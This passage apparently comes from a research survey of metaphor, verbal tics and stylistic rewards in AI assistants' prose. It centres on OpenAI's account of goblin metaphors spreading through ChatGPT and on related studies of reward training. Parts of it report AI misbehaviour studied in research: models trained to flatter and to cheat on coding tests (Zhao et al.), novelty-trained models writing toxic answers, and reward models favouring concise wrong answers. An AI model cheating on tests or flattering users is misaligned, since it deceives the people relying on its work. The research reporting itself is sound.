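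The sample endings suggest that rewarding novelty does not necessarily produce ornate prose. The original Llama's ending includes the phrase "wove a tapestry of secrets, stories, and whispered promises", and GPT-4o's includes "a magical fort of pillows and fairy lights". In the ending from the version trained for novelty, the guests try to break a record for silence and discover that they can hear each other's thoughts. In the ending from the version trained for surprise, they "operate on each other to implant a permanent adrenaline gland". Both ideas are stranger than GPT-4o's, but the wording is almost entirely literal. The human answers in the training data were probably plain too, since people taking a creativity test have little time to polish.

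The samples also suggest that training replaced one habit with another. Of the ten endings by models trained on these preferences, three have the guests take part in an experiment and a fourth has them build a laboratory. This may be because about 40% of the training pairs came from tasks that asked for experiments, hypotheses or research questions, but one ending per model is too few to be sure. More seriously, Ismayilzada and colleagues noticed that their models wrote unsafe or toxic answers more often, even when the prompt didn't ask for them. Novelty may not be the only cause, because the data included tests of malevolent creativity.

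Later work pursues the same goal with different methods. Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, reward quality and differences in meaning together. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) first trains a model on a varied collection of creative writing, so that reinforcement learning has more variety to draw on. Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CreativeInstruct*, trained a model to insert a marker before passages to be written more freely, as a base model would write them. Annotators rated its stories more creative than those of the ordinary trained model in 70.3% of cases, and the researchers report no loss of quality.

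These gains may be shallower than they look. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* found that variety in story openings and emotional arcs collapsed even in models trained to preserve diversity. Standard measures based on words and embeddings can miss this loss.

The methods of Chung and Ismayilzada can also miss verbal tics, because they compare answers to the same prompt, while a daily reader sees answers to different prompts. A model could use the desk metaphor in only one of sixteen explanations of a slow laptop and still use it again to explain phones, budgets and human memory.

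### Learning from editors

A rater who dislikes the metaphors in both answers still has to choose one answer, but an editor can replace a metaphor with something better. In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) trained reward models on such edits. Their earlier work found AI writing full of clichés, purple prose, poor sentence structure and unnecessary exposition, and they also mention redundancy and a lack of subtext. The examples in this table are invented to illustrate the four main faults.

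| Fault | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Cliché | Her heart skipped a beat. | She put the letter down. |
| Purple prose | Moonlight spilled like molten silver over the slumbering lawn. | The lawn was bright enough to read on. |
| Unnecessary exposition | He slammed the door, because he was angry. | He slammed the door. |
| Poor sentence structure | Walking home, the rain began, and she was tired. | She was tired, and it began to rain as she walked home. |

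Clichés and purple prose are both faults of figurative language, but they call for different remedies. Rewarding novelty should reduce clichés and might increase purple prose, while favoring typical wording could do the reverse.

The training data came from 1,282 AI-written paragraphs of fiction and non-fiction, each with a version that an expert had improved, usually in about eight places. In each preference pair, the researchers labeled the edited version as chosen and the original as rejected. They showed the model each pair in both orders so it couldn't learn to favor a position. They also trained it on quality scores from 1 to 10 for the paragraphs before and after editing.

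Such pairs are closer to minimal pairs than ordinary preference data is, because both versions follow the same instruction and share much of their wording. But the edited version is always labeled as better, so a reward model could learn to recognize unedited AI prose instead of good prose. The researchers' benchmark, which combines five sets of human preferences, helps to check this. The percentages show how often each system picked the preferred text. Pangram detects AI writing and was not designed to judge quality.

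| Texts compared | Who chose | Edit-trained model | Pangram | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human against AI (Synthetic Mirror) | Experts | 99.8% | 100% | 7.5% |
| Mixed (Art or Artifice) | Experts | 80.6% | 72.6% | 56.2% |
| AI drafts and edited versions (LAMP) | Experts | 72.6% | 56.5% | 37.8% |
| Human against human (Style Mimic) | Experts | 67.3% | 47.3% | 47.7% |
| AI against AI (LM Arena) | Crowd | 51.0% | 48.4% | 55.4% |
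| Average | | 74.3% | 65.0% | 40.9% |

A model can score perfectly in the first row just by recognizing AI prose. On the other four sets, the edit-trained model averages 68% and Pangram 56%, so the edit-trained model did learn something about quality. The clearest evidence is its 67.3% on pairs of human texts, which contain no AI prose to recognize.

In the last row, the model did no better than chance at predicting the crowd's choices. Ordinary users may not share the editors' taste, or they may vote mostly on things other than prose. The votes are also hard to predict, since even the best system on that set, OpenAI's o3, scored only 59.6%.

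In one example, a language model preferred its own paragraph to one by the Nobel literature laureate Annie Ernaux. It praised its own imagery and criticized Ernaux's descriptions as literal. Models' stated reasons are often unreliable, but an editor would be unlikely to give these reasons.

Chakrabarty and colleagues used their reward model to select edited drafts, not to train a writing model. They trained GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B to find and rewrite weak phrases in a draft, then generated twenty edited versions of each of 100 drafts. They discarded any version that the reward model scored below the original draft. Nine professional writers, who were not told to look for particular faults, then ranked the original draft, a random remaining version and the version with the highest reward. Three writers ranked each set.

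The highest-scoring version had the best average rank, 1.58, compared with 2.09 for the random edit and 2.26 for the draft. It ranked first in fiction, non-fiction and marketing. About three quarters of the improvement over the draft came from using the reward model to choose an edit instead of picking one at random. Writers agreed with the model's rankings 66% of the time, but for pairs scored within half a point of each other, an individual writer agreed only 55% of the time. This is a reason not to give small score differences much weight in training.

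### One figure in the wrong places

*Artificial Epanorthosis* (Boggia, 2026) studied a single habit, replacing a modest claim with a grander one, as in "This is not a course. It is a journey of transformation." Rhetoricians call this kind of correction epanorthosis. It can be literal, but the grander half often contains a metaphor. For example, an assistant might write, "Your laptop isn't slow. It's overcrowded."

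Boggia counted "not X but Y" and similar constructions per 10,000 words in English texts written by people and by three sizes of Anthropic's Claude.

| Kind of writing | People | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 14.9 | 33.5 |
| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 |

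Only the overuse in oratory (p = 0.03) and the underuse in informal answers (p = 0.05) were significant, and neither would remain significant after correcting for testing seven kinds of writing. The human speeches are also old, by presidents such as Jefferson and Lincoln.

The underuse may come from the counting method. In a check on Italian texts, 82% of the constructions that Boggia's program found in model writing were real corrections, compared with only 17% in human writing, where people mostly used the same words for ordinary contrasts. If those rates applied to the English texts, Claude's informal answers would contain about 1.1 real corrections per 10,000 words and people's about 1.4, which is almost no difference. In oratory, the figures would be about 27 and 2.5, so the overuse would be much greater than reported. The adjustment is rough because the program's accuracy varied between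 genres and it missed some corrections.

Boggia then tried several ways to reduce the figure in Italian, where human rates are about 14 per 10,000 words in oratory and 12 in argument.

| Method | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain versions | 60.3 | 68.9 |
| Imitating the plain versions from 797 pairs | 75.4 | 1.7 |
| One-line instruction to Claude, oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 |
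| One-line instruction to Claude, argument | 56.9 | 17.2 |
| One-line instruction to Claude, promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 |
| Keeping the best of six drafts | 59.9 | 20.9 |
| Rewriting the draft | 59.9 | 0.0 |

DPO failed even though the model learned to rank the training pairs correctly. The DPO loss falls whenever the plain version becomes more probable relative to the emphatic one, which can happen without the model writing more plainly on new subjects. Imitation directly raises the probability of plain writing. But the second attempt also used more data and a larger adapter (the small set of added weights that stores what the model learns), so the comparison doesn't prove that imitation is the better method. The rise after DPO could be chance, since Boggia did not test it for significance.

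The adapter removed the figure almost completely, which was more than Boggia wanted, but its strength can be reduced. In argumentative essays, the rate was 12.3 at three-quarters strength, close to the human rate of 12. In oratory, the figure was already gone at half strength. In promotional text, the rate rose from 68.5 to 96.0 at quarter strength. No single setting suited all three kinds of writing, although each of these rates comes from only twelve texts.

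Boggia attributes the overuse mainly to raters who reward confident, emphatic phrasing. The experiments don't test that explanation. Testing it would require comparing the same model before and after preference training.

### What disappears along with the habit

A lower count doesn't show what the model writes instead. In Boggia's example of a plain version, "I am not a consultant. I am an architect of change" becomes a statement that the speaker works as a consultant, with a focus on organisational change. The edit removes both the correction and the metaphor, so an adapter trained on many such pairs could learn to avoid metaphors in general, including apt ones. If the edits removed only the correction, the model might keep the worn metaphor and write "This course is a journey of transformation". Boggia's measure would give both results the same score. Boggia read some of the adapter's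 outputs and found them coherent, but did not measure whether they kept their meaning.

There is more reason to think the edit-based reward model preserved good figures of speech, because people who know good prose judged each passage as a whole. Even if the edits removed some apt metaphors, the writers preferred the edited versions. But the study did not count metaphors before and after editing. The passages were also stories, articles and advertisements, and a writer might keep a metaphor in a short story but cut it from an answer about tax.

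To learn whether a correction removes good figures of speech along with bad ones, researchers would have to mark which figures are apt in texts from before and after training. If the number of figures falls from fifty to twenty, the thirty lost could all be bad or could include every good one. The researchers should also count habits that the correction did not target. A correction could also overshoot, since some reward models corrected for length came to prefer concise wrong answers.

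Written rules are another way to control style. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI retired much of the detailed style guidance in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the overall update by saying that more capable models need to understand people's intentions and values well enough to use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover.

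Boggia's results offer a small test of whether more capable models judge style better. The two larger Claude models overused one figure, the correction, but followed an explicit rule against it better than the smallest model did. Without an instruction to avoid it, the larger models used it in English speeches 37 and 46 times per 10,000 words, while the smallest used it 15 times, matching the human rate. When Boggia told the models in Italian to avoid it, the two larger ones stopped completely and the smallest only halved its use.

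## OpenAI's investigation of creature metaphors in ChatGPT

While training ChatGPT to adopt a playful personality, OpenAI unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins, gremlins and other creatures. The metaphors then also appeared in answers to users who had never chosen that personality. This was close to an experiment in rewarding metaphor alone. OpenAI's account, published on April 29, 2026, is the most direct evidence so far of a stylistic reward changing the prose of a widely used assistant.

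The creature in these metaphors often stands for a small, annoying fault. Asked why a laptop slows down, ChatGPT might say that a little goblin in one of the tabs is eating the memory. This whimsical usage has a precedent in the word "gremlin", which the blogger andreea, in *How an RL glitch accidentally transforms into internet culture*, traces to Royal Air Force crews in the 1920s, who used it for aircraft malfunctions they couldn't explain.

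### A rising count

After GPT-5.1 came out in November 2025, users complained that it was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking its answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked the team to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. OpenAI did not find these increases especially alarming at the time.

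A rise of 175% means that the word became 2.75 times as common, but OpenAI did not publish the starting rate. The word could have gone from one answer in a million to 2.75 in a million, or from one in a hundred to 2.75 in a hundred. OpenAI did not publish error bars either, though random error is probably small given ChatGPT's traffic. People's requests also change between versions, which is a bigger source of uncertainty. As andreea points out, some users may have picked up the joke from the model and repeated it back.

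### The Nerdy personality

GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in creature metaphors in March 2026. Gizmodo reports that some users complained of seeing "goblin" in "almost every conversation." OpenAI investigated again and found that the metaphors were concentrated among users who had selected "Nerdy," one of several personalities ChatGPT offered. Selecting it added a system prompt, a set of instructions that the model reads before the user's message. The Nerdy prompt told the model to "undercut pretension through playful use of language" and to enjoy the world's strangeness.

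Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but contained 66.7% of its "goblin" mentions. On average, a Nerdy response therefore had about 78 times as many mentions as other responses. How often a reader saw the word depends on the overall rate, which OpenAI did not report. The table shows how often someone who reads twenty answers a day would see a mention at three possible rates, assuming no answer has more than one.

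| Overall rate | With Nerdy | Without Nerdy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 answer in 10,000 | Every 19 days | Every 4 years |
| 1 answer in 1,000 | Every 2 days | Every 5 months |
| 1 answer in 100 | 5 times a day | Every 2 weeks |

The complaints Gizmodo mentions seem to match the bottom row of the table, or to come from people who talk to ChatGPT in a way that leads it to use creature metaphors.

OpenAI argues that if the metaphors came from a broad internet trend, they would have spread more evenly across ChatGPT. This argument is weaker than it looks, because a model told to be playful will use more playful internet slang even if nobody rewards the slang. andreea considers the argument reasonable but insufficient, and suggests that the vocabulary came from internet culture and the reward then reinforced it. The uneven spread is just as consistent with that explanation.

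### What the reward favored

The better evidence comes from training. OpenAI used Codex, its coding tool, to compare rollouts, the answers a model writes during reinforcement learning, that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with rollouts for the same task that did not. Using the same task is important because a request for a fantasy story makes goblins more likely and might also earn unusual scores for other reasons. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out. It scored the answers with the creature words higher in 76.2% of the datasets in the audit.

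The 76.2% figure is the share of datasets in which the reward favored creatures. It doesn't measure how often an answer with a goblin beat its rival, or by how much. The smallest number of datasets that gives 76.2% is 21, of which 16 would have favored creatures. If the reward had no bias either way and each dataset were an independent coin toss, 16 or more would favor creatures only about 1.3% of the time, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The size of the advantage would be more informative, although even a small one could matter after training has amplified it.

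These comparisons are also far from minimal pairs. An answer that mentions a goblin is probably more playful throughout, and OpenAI wanted this reward to favor playfulness. The signal may therefore have favored the goblin or the jokes around it. OpenAI could have separated the two by replacing "goblin" with "bug" in the same answers and rescoring them, but it reports no such test.

The habit would grow in much the same way whether the reward favored creature metaphors specifically or playfulness in general, because reinforcement learning makes whole answers more likely, including any word that happens to appear in them. The distinction matters a lot for the fix, because a reward for playfulness in general would still encourage some other running joke after the creature metaphors were removed.

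### Spread without the prompt

The Nerdy reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, so it alone did not explain why other users saw mentions of goblins. To find out whether the style was carrying over, OpenAI tracked how often the creature words appeared during training with and without the prompt. Mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in both cases.

A simple mechanism could produce this pattern. A language model gives every possible next word a raw score, and the word's probability is proportional to the exponential of that score. If training adds the same amount to the score of "goblin" with and without the Nerdy prompt, its probability grows by the same factor in both cases, as long as the word stays rare. The word can therefore remain far more common with the prompt while growing just as fast without it. Adding 1 to the score multiplies the probability by about 2.7,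 close to the rise that OpenAI measured after GPT-5.1.

OpenAI writes cautiously that the evidence "suggests" the wider habit came from Nerdy training. The two curves could also have risen together because of a common cause, such as another reward in the same run that favored informal answers in every condition. Training the same model again without the Nerdy reward would show whether mentions of goblins still increase outside Nerdy. OpenAI reports no result from such a run, which would be expensive.

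### How rewarded answers became training data

Reinforcement learning was only part of the process. OpenAI describes a loop with five steps:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin."
3. The word appears more often in the model's rollouts.
4. Developers use some of those rollouts for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers.
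5. The model becomes more inclined to use the word.

Once the fourth step puts the answers in a collection of training examples, a model will imitate them even if the reward is gone. Before that step, the model uses "goblin" often because a reward favors it, so removing the reward removes the pressure to use the word. If developers also store an answer without the personality prompt that produced it, the model learns to use "goblin" in its ordinary answers. OpenAI doesn't say whether it kept the prompts.

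OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as tics, but most mentions of frogs were legitimate. These findings support the loop but don't measure its effect. As andreea notes, the account doesn't give the share of the fine-tuning data that models had written. It also doesn't show how much the prompt, the reward and the recycled answers each contributed to the habit.

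### The remedies, and why GPT-5.5 kept the habit

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026. It also removed the reward that favored goblins from training and filtered out training data containing creature words. GPT-5.4 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, mentioned goblins less after the retirement. Based on the published shares, mentions would have fallen by about two thirds if former Nerdy users then saw them at the same rate as everyone else.

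GPT-5.5 used the creature words more than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy setting. This is probably the most convincing sign that the habit had spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI says GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause. Employees who tested the model in Codex noticed the goblins immediately. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, the researcher Jakub Pachocki asked GPT-5.5 to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin.

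OpenAI instructed Codex never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant." The instruction appears twice in more than 3,500 words of base instructions, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive To 'Never Talk About Goblins'*. Engadget's *ChatGPT developed a goblin obsession after OpenAI tried to make it nerdy* (2026) reports that the public learned of the matter from this line after GPT-5.5's release, and that OpenAI published its explanation once enough people were talking about it.

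Critics have charged that OpenAI treated the symptom rather than the cause. andreea argues that the instruction merely suppresses a behavior the model has already learned, and that such instructions can fail in long conversations or when other instructions conflict with them. This fairly describes the Codex fix, and OpenAI more or less concedes the point by printing a command that removes the instruction for anyone who wants the creature metaphors back. The criticism is less fair to the other remedies, removing a reward and cleaning the data, which act on the cause but could only help models that OpenAI had yet to train.

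Andreea's more serious objection is that OpenAI noticed this tic because it was funny and easy to count. A reward that favored creatures may also have favored certain sentence rhythms, kinds of joke or ways of building an explanation, and a filter for "goblin" would not catch those. The original complaint was about overfamiliarity, but OpenAI never returns to it in the published account. OpenAI could have used the same data to check, for example, whether GPT-5.1 also flattered people more.

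### Gremlins before GPT-5.1

ChatGPT used "gremlin" and "goblin" before GPT-5.1, and OpenAI acknowledges that the pattern may have started earlier. For *The Gremlins and Goblins in ChatGPT* (2026), a post on the linguistics blog Ace Linguist, the blogger searched old chats and found "gremlin" in a GPT-4o answer from November 23, 2024, a year before GPT-5.1. "Gremlin" became frequent in March and April 2025, and "goblin" first appeared on March 27 of that year.

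Ace Linguist connects the creature words with casual conversation. ChatGPT used them when the blogger wrote informally, but Codex, which the blogger addresses in an authoritative tone, never did. The words probably imitate the humor of Tumblr, a blogging site whose users call themselves gremlins and goblins. OpenAI reportedly agreed in 2024 to train on Tumblr's posts, and made a similar deal with Reddit that year, but the blogger admits that any link between the words and either deal is a guess.

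One person's chat history can't show how common the words were, but it shows that they appeared before the rise OpenAI measured. This fits the rest of the account, since reinforcement learning can only make more frequent what a model already writes occasionally. The 175% rise remains partly unexplained, because OpenAI identified the Nerdy reward while investigating GPT-5.4 and did not separately show that the same reward was responsible in November.

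Arena, the company behind LMArena, said that a plot of its own traffic confirmed the trend and that it gave GPT-5.5 no instruction against gremlins. The post *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quoted Arena before OpenAI published its explanation.

The post's own tests mostly failed to show the habit of mentioning goblins. Asked ten times for a creature starting with G, GPT-5.5 answered "giraffe" every time. Asked ten times what it would like to discuss in a conversation about fantasy and adventure, it never mentioned goblins. The author concluded that the evidence counted against the habit being a side effect of RLHF, but OpenAI's account soon contradicted this.

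Anyone looking for verbal tics can learn from this failure. A model could mention goblins in as many as one in four answers and still produce ten without one, and a far lower rate would annoy someone who uses the assistant all day. The questions were also about creatures, whereas the habit was to mention creatures in answers about other things. A better test would send thousands of ordinary requests, such as help with a failing program, and count the unrequested mentions of creatures.

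### Whose taste was it?

Before OpenAI explained the goblins, several people guessed that human raters had caused them. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who suspected that a couple of raters had been very fond of goblin imagery and that training had overemphasized their feedback. Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's character at Anthropic, hoped that the raters just loved goblins.

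OpenAI's findings support Alexander's idea that training exaggerated a reward, but they are not evidence about raters' own taste. OpenAI designed this reward to encourage a personality whose prompt asks for playful language, so any rater who applied it properly would have preferred playful answers, even one who found them tiresome. OpenAI also doesn't say what produced the scores. andreea lists a separate reward model, an AI judge, human preferences and a style classifier as possibilities. If an AI judge equated quirky metaphors with a good personality, the preference may not have come from a person.

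The case is strong evidence that a reward for style can spread, but weak evidence that ordinary raters over-reward whimsy. Daily users also disagreed. Some complained, while Engadget's writer wanted OpenAI to leave the creatures alone. A commenter on the Goblin Mode post had asked GPT-5.5 for a wry sense of humor and told it the goblins were welcome, and it mentioned goblins and tiny hats every other turn.

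### Why some habits travel

OpenAI showed that the habit spread but did not explain why. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied the cause in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, using two small open models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B. They trained each model to imitate answers containing the word "goblin" under one system prompt, then counted uses of the word under that prompt and others. They did this with each of fifteen system prompts and repeated it for three other behaviors, including flattery and cheating on coding tests, producing 120 trained models.

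Their explanation is that a model has a default persona, the helpful assistant it plays when nobody gives it a role, and that this persona influences every other role it takes on. The closer a training prompt is to this default, the more the training should therefore change the model's behavior under other prompts. They measured closeness by averaging the model's internal state over 10,000 web texts with each prompt and comparing that average with the one for no prompt. To measure how narrow the effect of training was, they subtracted a behavior's average rate under the other prompts from its rate under its training prompt.

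Habits learned under prompts further from the default tended to stay more confined to those prompts, with average correlations of 0.72 for Qwen and 0.59 for Llama. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" made goblins appear under many other prompts. After training under a playful prompt, the closest in the experiment to Nerdy, the goblin rate was about 62 percentage points higher under that prompt than the average under the others, which was therefore at most 38%. When the researchers first trained the model to respond to ordinary web text under the playful prompt as it would by default, the gap shrank to 51 points. The same step reduced the gap for flattery from 26 points to 6. These results give the theory some causal support, although the effect for goblins was modest.

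Earlier training also affected the size of the gap. If a model had already learned to say "goblin" without a system prompt, training it again under another prompt left a gap of only 5 points, compared with 64 otherwise, partly because the model was already using the word everywhere. ChatGPT may have been in a similar position by GPT-5.5, if recycled answers had already made the creatures part of its default voice.

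Zhao and colleagues also tried to keep a habit local by penalizing the model during training for drifting from a reference persona. In reinforcement learning, the penalty cut cheating on tests from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tried, and the model kept its gains in accuracy. A developer who wanted a playful personality could try something similar by rewarding jokes under the playful prompt and penalizing any change when that prompt is absent. This would need testing with a mild stylistic reward, since these models learned "goblin" by imitating answers that all contained the word.

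Deliberate training often has the opposite problem. Lindsey (2026), of Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. It seems odd that honesty or kindness should be hard to spread across contexts when OpenAI couldn't stop goblin metaphors from spreading.

Much of the contrast comes from how people judge success. OpenAI's goblins spread in relative terms, but they remained about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere, which could count as quite narrow by Zhao and colleagues' measure. A character trait has to appear nearly every time it is relevant, while a tic only has to appear often enough for people to notice. If Anthropic trained Claude to admit uncertainty in one setting and the behavior rose from 1% to 2.75% of relevant answers in another, its researchers would reasonably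 call the training a failure. The same relative rise in goblins would be enough for users to complain.

Using the word "goblin" and being honest also differ in what the model has to learn. "Goblin" fits into an explanation of almost anything, whereas honesty requires different behavior when a user asks about a bug, a diagnosis or a poem. There is also a selection effect. OpenAI investigated the goblin metaphors because they had spread, and tics that stayed within one personality probably went unnoticed.

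### After GPT-5.5

OpenAI's published figures stop with GPT-5.5. No later report appears to have measured whether GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 stopped using creature metaphors, used them less often or developed another verbal habit. andreea expects a replacement, arguing that a model trained not to mention goblins will develop another stylistic marker. A replacement is more likely if a general reward for charm remained after the cleanup than if OpenAI removed the whole incentive.

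Testing this prediction would require sending the same everyday requests to GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and their successors, without any instruction about creatures, and counting every playful figure of speech. Counting only "goblin" wouldn't be enough, because a filter aimed at the word would lower that count whether or not the prediction was correct. If the creatures disappeared but the total stayed the same, other playful figures of speech would have replaced them.

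## Changes in assistants' prose across model versions

OpenAI's investigation covered one company's assistant and a few creatures. To find out whether assistants' prose in general has become more figurative, researchers need text on the same topics from several versions of several models, and human writing from before ChatGPT for comparison.

### Scores for metaphor and flourish

In *AI Tells*, Druck (2026) compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 on the same topics by nine models from the GPT, Claude and Gemini families, with 10,000 from each model. Druck is the chief AI officer of Graphite, a marketing company that sells search optimization, so this is company research rather than an academic study. Graphite has put the articles online, so others can check the results.

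Most of the study concerns "tells", which are words and patterns that a model uses at least twice as often as human writers do. Druck and colleagues found nearly 13,000 of them, few of which involve metaphor. They also scored the articles for mannered prose, Anthropic's term for using metaphor and flourish instead of direct statement. *Write better with Claude Fable 5.1*, a tutorial from DAIR.AI Academy, quotes Anthropic's example, in which a writer replaces "a parameter worth varying" with "a dial worth turning." The definition comes from an instruction that Anthropic offers users who want plainer answers, so the company evidently knows about the habit.

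Claude Opus 5 served as the judge and scored articles on 1,000 of the topics from 0 to 100, according to Graphite's update of *AI Tells* (2026), which added Claude Opus 5.5. Most of the averages below come from *Claude Opus 5.5 uses em-dashes 99% less often and sounds more human* (Franzen, 2026). The Opus 4 average is calculated from the 19% rise that Graphite reported between Opus 4 and Opus 5, and the Gemini average from the ratio of Gemini's score to the human score.

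| Writer | Mannered-prose score | Compared with people |
|---|---|---|
| People, before ChatGPT | 6.65 | 1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.91 | 1.2 times |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 10.57 | 1.6 times |
| Claude Opus 4 | about 14 | 2.1 times |
| Claude Opus 5 | 16.75 | 2.5 times |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | about 17 | 2.5 times |

Opus 5 was scoring articles for a fault, so favoritism would have lowered its own articles' scores. Instead, it gave them one of the highest averages. This might be because it is unusually good at spotting its own habits, but it marked Gemini's articles just as severely.

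The ratios are less reliable than the ranking. A score 2.5 times as high doesn't mean 2.5 times as many metaphors, because the judge's scale has no natural unit. If the judge gave a completely plain article 5 points, subtracting them would put Opus 5 at about seven times the human level and Astra at 1.8 times. The score also combines apt metaphors with silly ones, and figures of speech with other flourishes. It covers only web articles that the models wrote from one fixed prompt, whereas most complaints are about conversation.

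Graphite's counts of fixed patterns don't depend on a judge. The study comes closest to counting similes with the pattern "less like a … and more like", which Opus 5 used about 105 times as often as the human writers did. The pattern may still be rare in Opus 5's writing, because Graphite's public list includes patterns that occur in as few as 120 of a model's 10,000 articles, or about one in eighty.

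Claude's prose became more mannered between Opus 4 and Opus 5, then much less mannered than before with Opus 5.5. Druck told Franzen that developers probably test for particular habits and try to remove them, but called this a guess. However, the number of tells fell by only 4%, from 2,666 to 2,548. Opus 5.5 used "this matters" 116 times as often as people and "dependable" 23 times as often, and it wrote "can help you" eight times as often as Opus 5. Evidently, a model's prose can lose its metaphors and still have many verbal tics, including literal ones.

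The Economist's *How to spot AI writing* (2026) describes a similar turnover. The magazine had ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok write versions of its articles from summaries, and compared the results across 1.2 million words. "Delve" and "tapestry" had become less common, while the models now overused words such as "significant" and "consequences". The Economist concluded that AI prose becomes more human with every update. Graphite's data support this for Claude's overall choice of words but not for GPT's. Graphite measured how far each model's word frequencies differ from people's. The difference fell from 0.064 to 0.052 between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, but rose from 0.101 to 0.109 between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. Astra had the lowest mannered-prose score of the models in the table, but a less human vocabulary than either of the two newer Claude models.

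No academic study appears to have counted metaphors or similes across successive versions of a commercial assistant.

### Objections that misunderstand and worksheets that hope

Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026) come closest to this topic in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, because one of the features they counted is a common form of personification. They were looking for constructions that earlier research links to slower or more difficult reading. Their examples of these constructions come from the models' own answers.

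| Construction | Example |
|---|---|
| Inanimate subject with a verb that normally needs a living one | "the time objection misunderstands how service actually functions" |
| Noun used as a verb | "calendar it" |
| Three or more stacked nouns | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Relative clause without "that" | "the job you hate" |
| Word pair absent from a reference collection | "verified red" |

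They also measured how far apart grammatically connected words were, and how predictable each word was from the two before it.

The researchers collected text from nine leading or nearly leading models, including four versions of Claude and three of GPT-5.6, and from five small open models. The models chatted about subjects such as getting a first dog, fixed bugs in public software projects, and wrote essays for school assignments. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, played the human in the chats and coding sessions.

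All nine leading models used more inanimate subjects with animate verbs and more rare word combinations than people did. Most also stacked more nouns, put more distance between connected words, and dropped "that" from more relative clauses in conversation. For personification, however, the only human text was good essays by American students in grades 6 to 12, because the researchers did not score human chat or coding text for this feature. Other writers, such as newspaper columnists, might personify objections and worksheets as often as Claude does. For the grammatical features in chat, the human text was film and television subtitles rather than explanatory writing.

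A second comparison controls for content. Clark and colleagues translated each sentence into Japanese and back, which keeps most of the meaning but replaces the wording. The models' original sentences had more personification, nouns used as verbs and rare word pairs than the paraphrases did, so the models used these features even though alternatives were available. Machine translation makes the wording of any text more common, which exaggerates the difference. But this effect can't explain the whole difference, because translation changed the small Llama models' text much less.

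The most informative result comes from Olmo, a family of small open models. The gap between the originals and the paraphrases grew from the base model to the version trained to follow instructions, and grew again in the version trained to reason. This suggests that the habit comes largely from what developers do after pretraining. The step responsible is unclear because the versions differ in several ways, and the reasoning version also ran with a different system prompt.

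Claude Opus 5.5 used fewer of the difficult features than Opus 5 in 19 of 21 comparisons, and in eight of those the margins of error did not overlap. This agrees with the fall in Graphite's score, although one team counted constructions and the other relied on a judge. The agreement makes it more likely that the prose became plainer. But Clark and colleagues did not ask anyone to read the texts, so they did not show that people found Opus 5.5 easier to understand.

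### What a price on length does

Clark and colleagues attribute the dense style to training on answers that a program can check, such as solutions to math problems and fixes to code. Developers reward a correct solution whether or not anyone could follow the explanation. Shorter text is also useful because a model can process only a limited amount at once. Ordinary preference training tends to favor longer answers, so they consider it a less likely cause of the dense style.

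To test part of this account, they trained a small Qwen model to turn structured descriptions of events into sentences. Each event had at least two correct wordings, such as "the book the professor wrote" and "the book that the professor wrote." The model earned 1 point for a correct sentence in the right format, minus a penalty λ for every token. Some runs also included the usual drift penalty, β.

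The optimum follows from the formula in the first section. If the short version saves Δ tokens, its reward is λΔ higher, and training multiplies its odds by

exp(λΔ/β).

At the experiment's β of 0.04, a penalty of 0.01 per token multiplies the odds by about 1.3 for one token saved, a penalty of 0.03 by 2.1, and a penalty of 0.1 by 12. Without β, only the length of training limits the shift.

With β, the model used the short versions more as the penalty increased. Without β, any penalty led the model to drop "that" more than 98% of the time. People keep or drop the word depending on context, for example keeping it when what follows is hard to predict. The model also dropped "that" in phrases absent from the training, such as "sure the door was locked." Of four unrelated constructions tested, only one changed. The model shifted from "the roof of the old house" toward "the old house's roof,"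 but only without β.

This experiment shows that a length penalty can change a model's grammar even when no one asks for terse prose. It did not measure personification or metaphor, so it doesn't show that the penalty produces them. Clark and colleagues speculate that models use a verb like "bites" because it is shorter than "causes an issue."

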